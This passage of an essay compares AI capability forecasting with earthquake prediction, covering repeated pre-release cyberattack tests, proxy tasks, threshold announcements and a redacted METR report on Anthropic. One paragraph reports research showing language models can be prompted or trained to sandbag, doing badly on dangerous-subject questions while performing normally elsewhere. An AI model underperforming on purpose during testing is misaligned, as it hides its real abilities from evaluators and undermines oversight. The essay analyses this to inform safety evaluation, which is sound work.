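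There is also no agreed magnitude for a jump in AI. A forecaster could define one as a model two doublings above the previous trend and count how often this happens. At present, one person can call Mythos Preview a jump while another calls it a point on a faster curve, and they have no catalogue of jumps they can use to settle the disagreement.

### Models can be tested and faults cannot

The most important difference from earthquakes is that researchers can measure an AI's abilities directly. AISI ran its simulated attack ten times on the same model, and AISI could raise the token limit, change the tools and run the attack again. Seismologists could not repeat the Parkfield earthquake of 28 September 2004 with slightly more stress on the fault.

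Developers can also test a model during training and again after each change. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Anyone who tested only when a company announced a new model would have missed that improvement.

Testing an AI model before release resembles early warning systems such as ShakeAlert more than earthquake prediction. A developer can discover an ability after it has appeared but before outsiders can use it, with weeks to respond instead of the seconds ShakeAlert provides. This works without any trend or precursor, but only if the developer tests the model before staff use it widely inside the company and acts on the result.

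The analogy with earthquake prediction still partly holds, because direct tests have limits. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could help to kill people with a real weapon, so safety teams use substitute tasks. Performance on those tasks may be as uncertain a sign of the real danger as radon is of an earthquake. Testers may also miss an ability because they used poor tools or too few tokens. AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, by design.

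A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, whereas installing a creepmeter does not change how a fault slips. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt or train language models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while performing normally on others.

Long-term conditions are also less stable in AI than at Parkfield. The plates on either side of the San Andreas fault have moved at much the same rate throughout the historical record, so earthquakes from 1857 were at least relevant to one in 2004. AI developers keep changing their methods, and models from 2019 may have little bearing on those of 2026. AI could also speed up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote after the Anthropic assessment that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving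 faster. He still thought a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the process later. Past doubling times could overestimate future ones if such a feedback loop is operating, or underestimate them if the shortage is close.

Unlike earthquakes, AI shows a sustained rise in average ability, measured several times a year. The failure of earthquake precursors is relevant to the claim that warning signs will precede a departure from that rise, but it is no reason to expect the rise to stop or to reject every forecast based on it.

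### Threshold statements and public reassurance

When a developer announces that a model is below a danger threshold, it is reporting the results of particular tests against a particular definition, but people may take this to mean that the model is safe. At L'Aquila in 2009, an official turned the experts' view that a large earthquake was unlikely into an assurance that there was no danger.

Governments faced this problem with AI in December 2026. Several companies had told American officials about discoveries by AI that affect some of the encryption systems now in use. On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to those systems. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption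 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

These statements are compatible, because a flaw may be of little use to attackers today and still justify starting a slow and expensive replacement. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a better method, so even a distant threat matters for secrets that must be kept for years. But the journalist Eric Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the warnings had confused people and that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

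The American agencies did better than the officials at L'Aquila in one respect, because they told network operators what to do. But they gave no probability, and too few details of the companies' discoveries were public for most readers to judge the danger themselves.

METR's report on Anthropic had a similar weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions, saying the material could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt METR's independence because it relies on the company for access. METR did disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected, so readers could see where they were taking its word.

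The report also showed that a threshold can be crossed without an announcement. Anthropic's safety policy includes a level for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, roughly double the usual pace. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that level. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.
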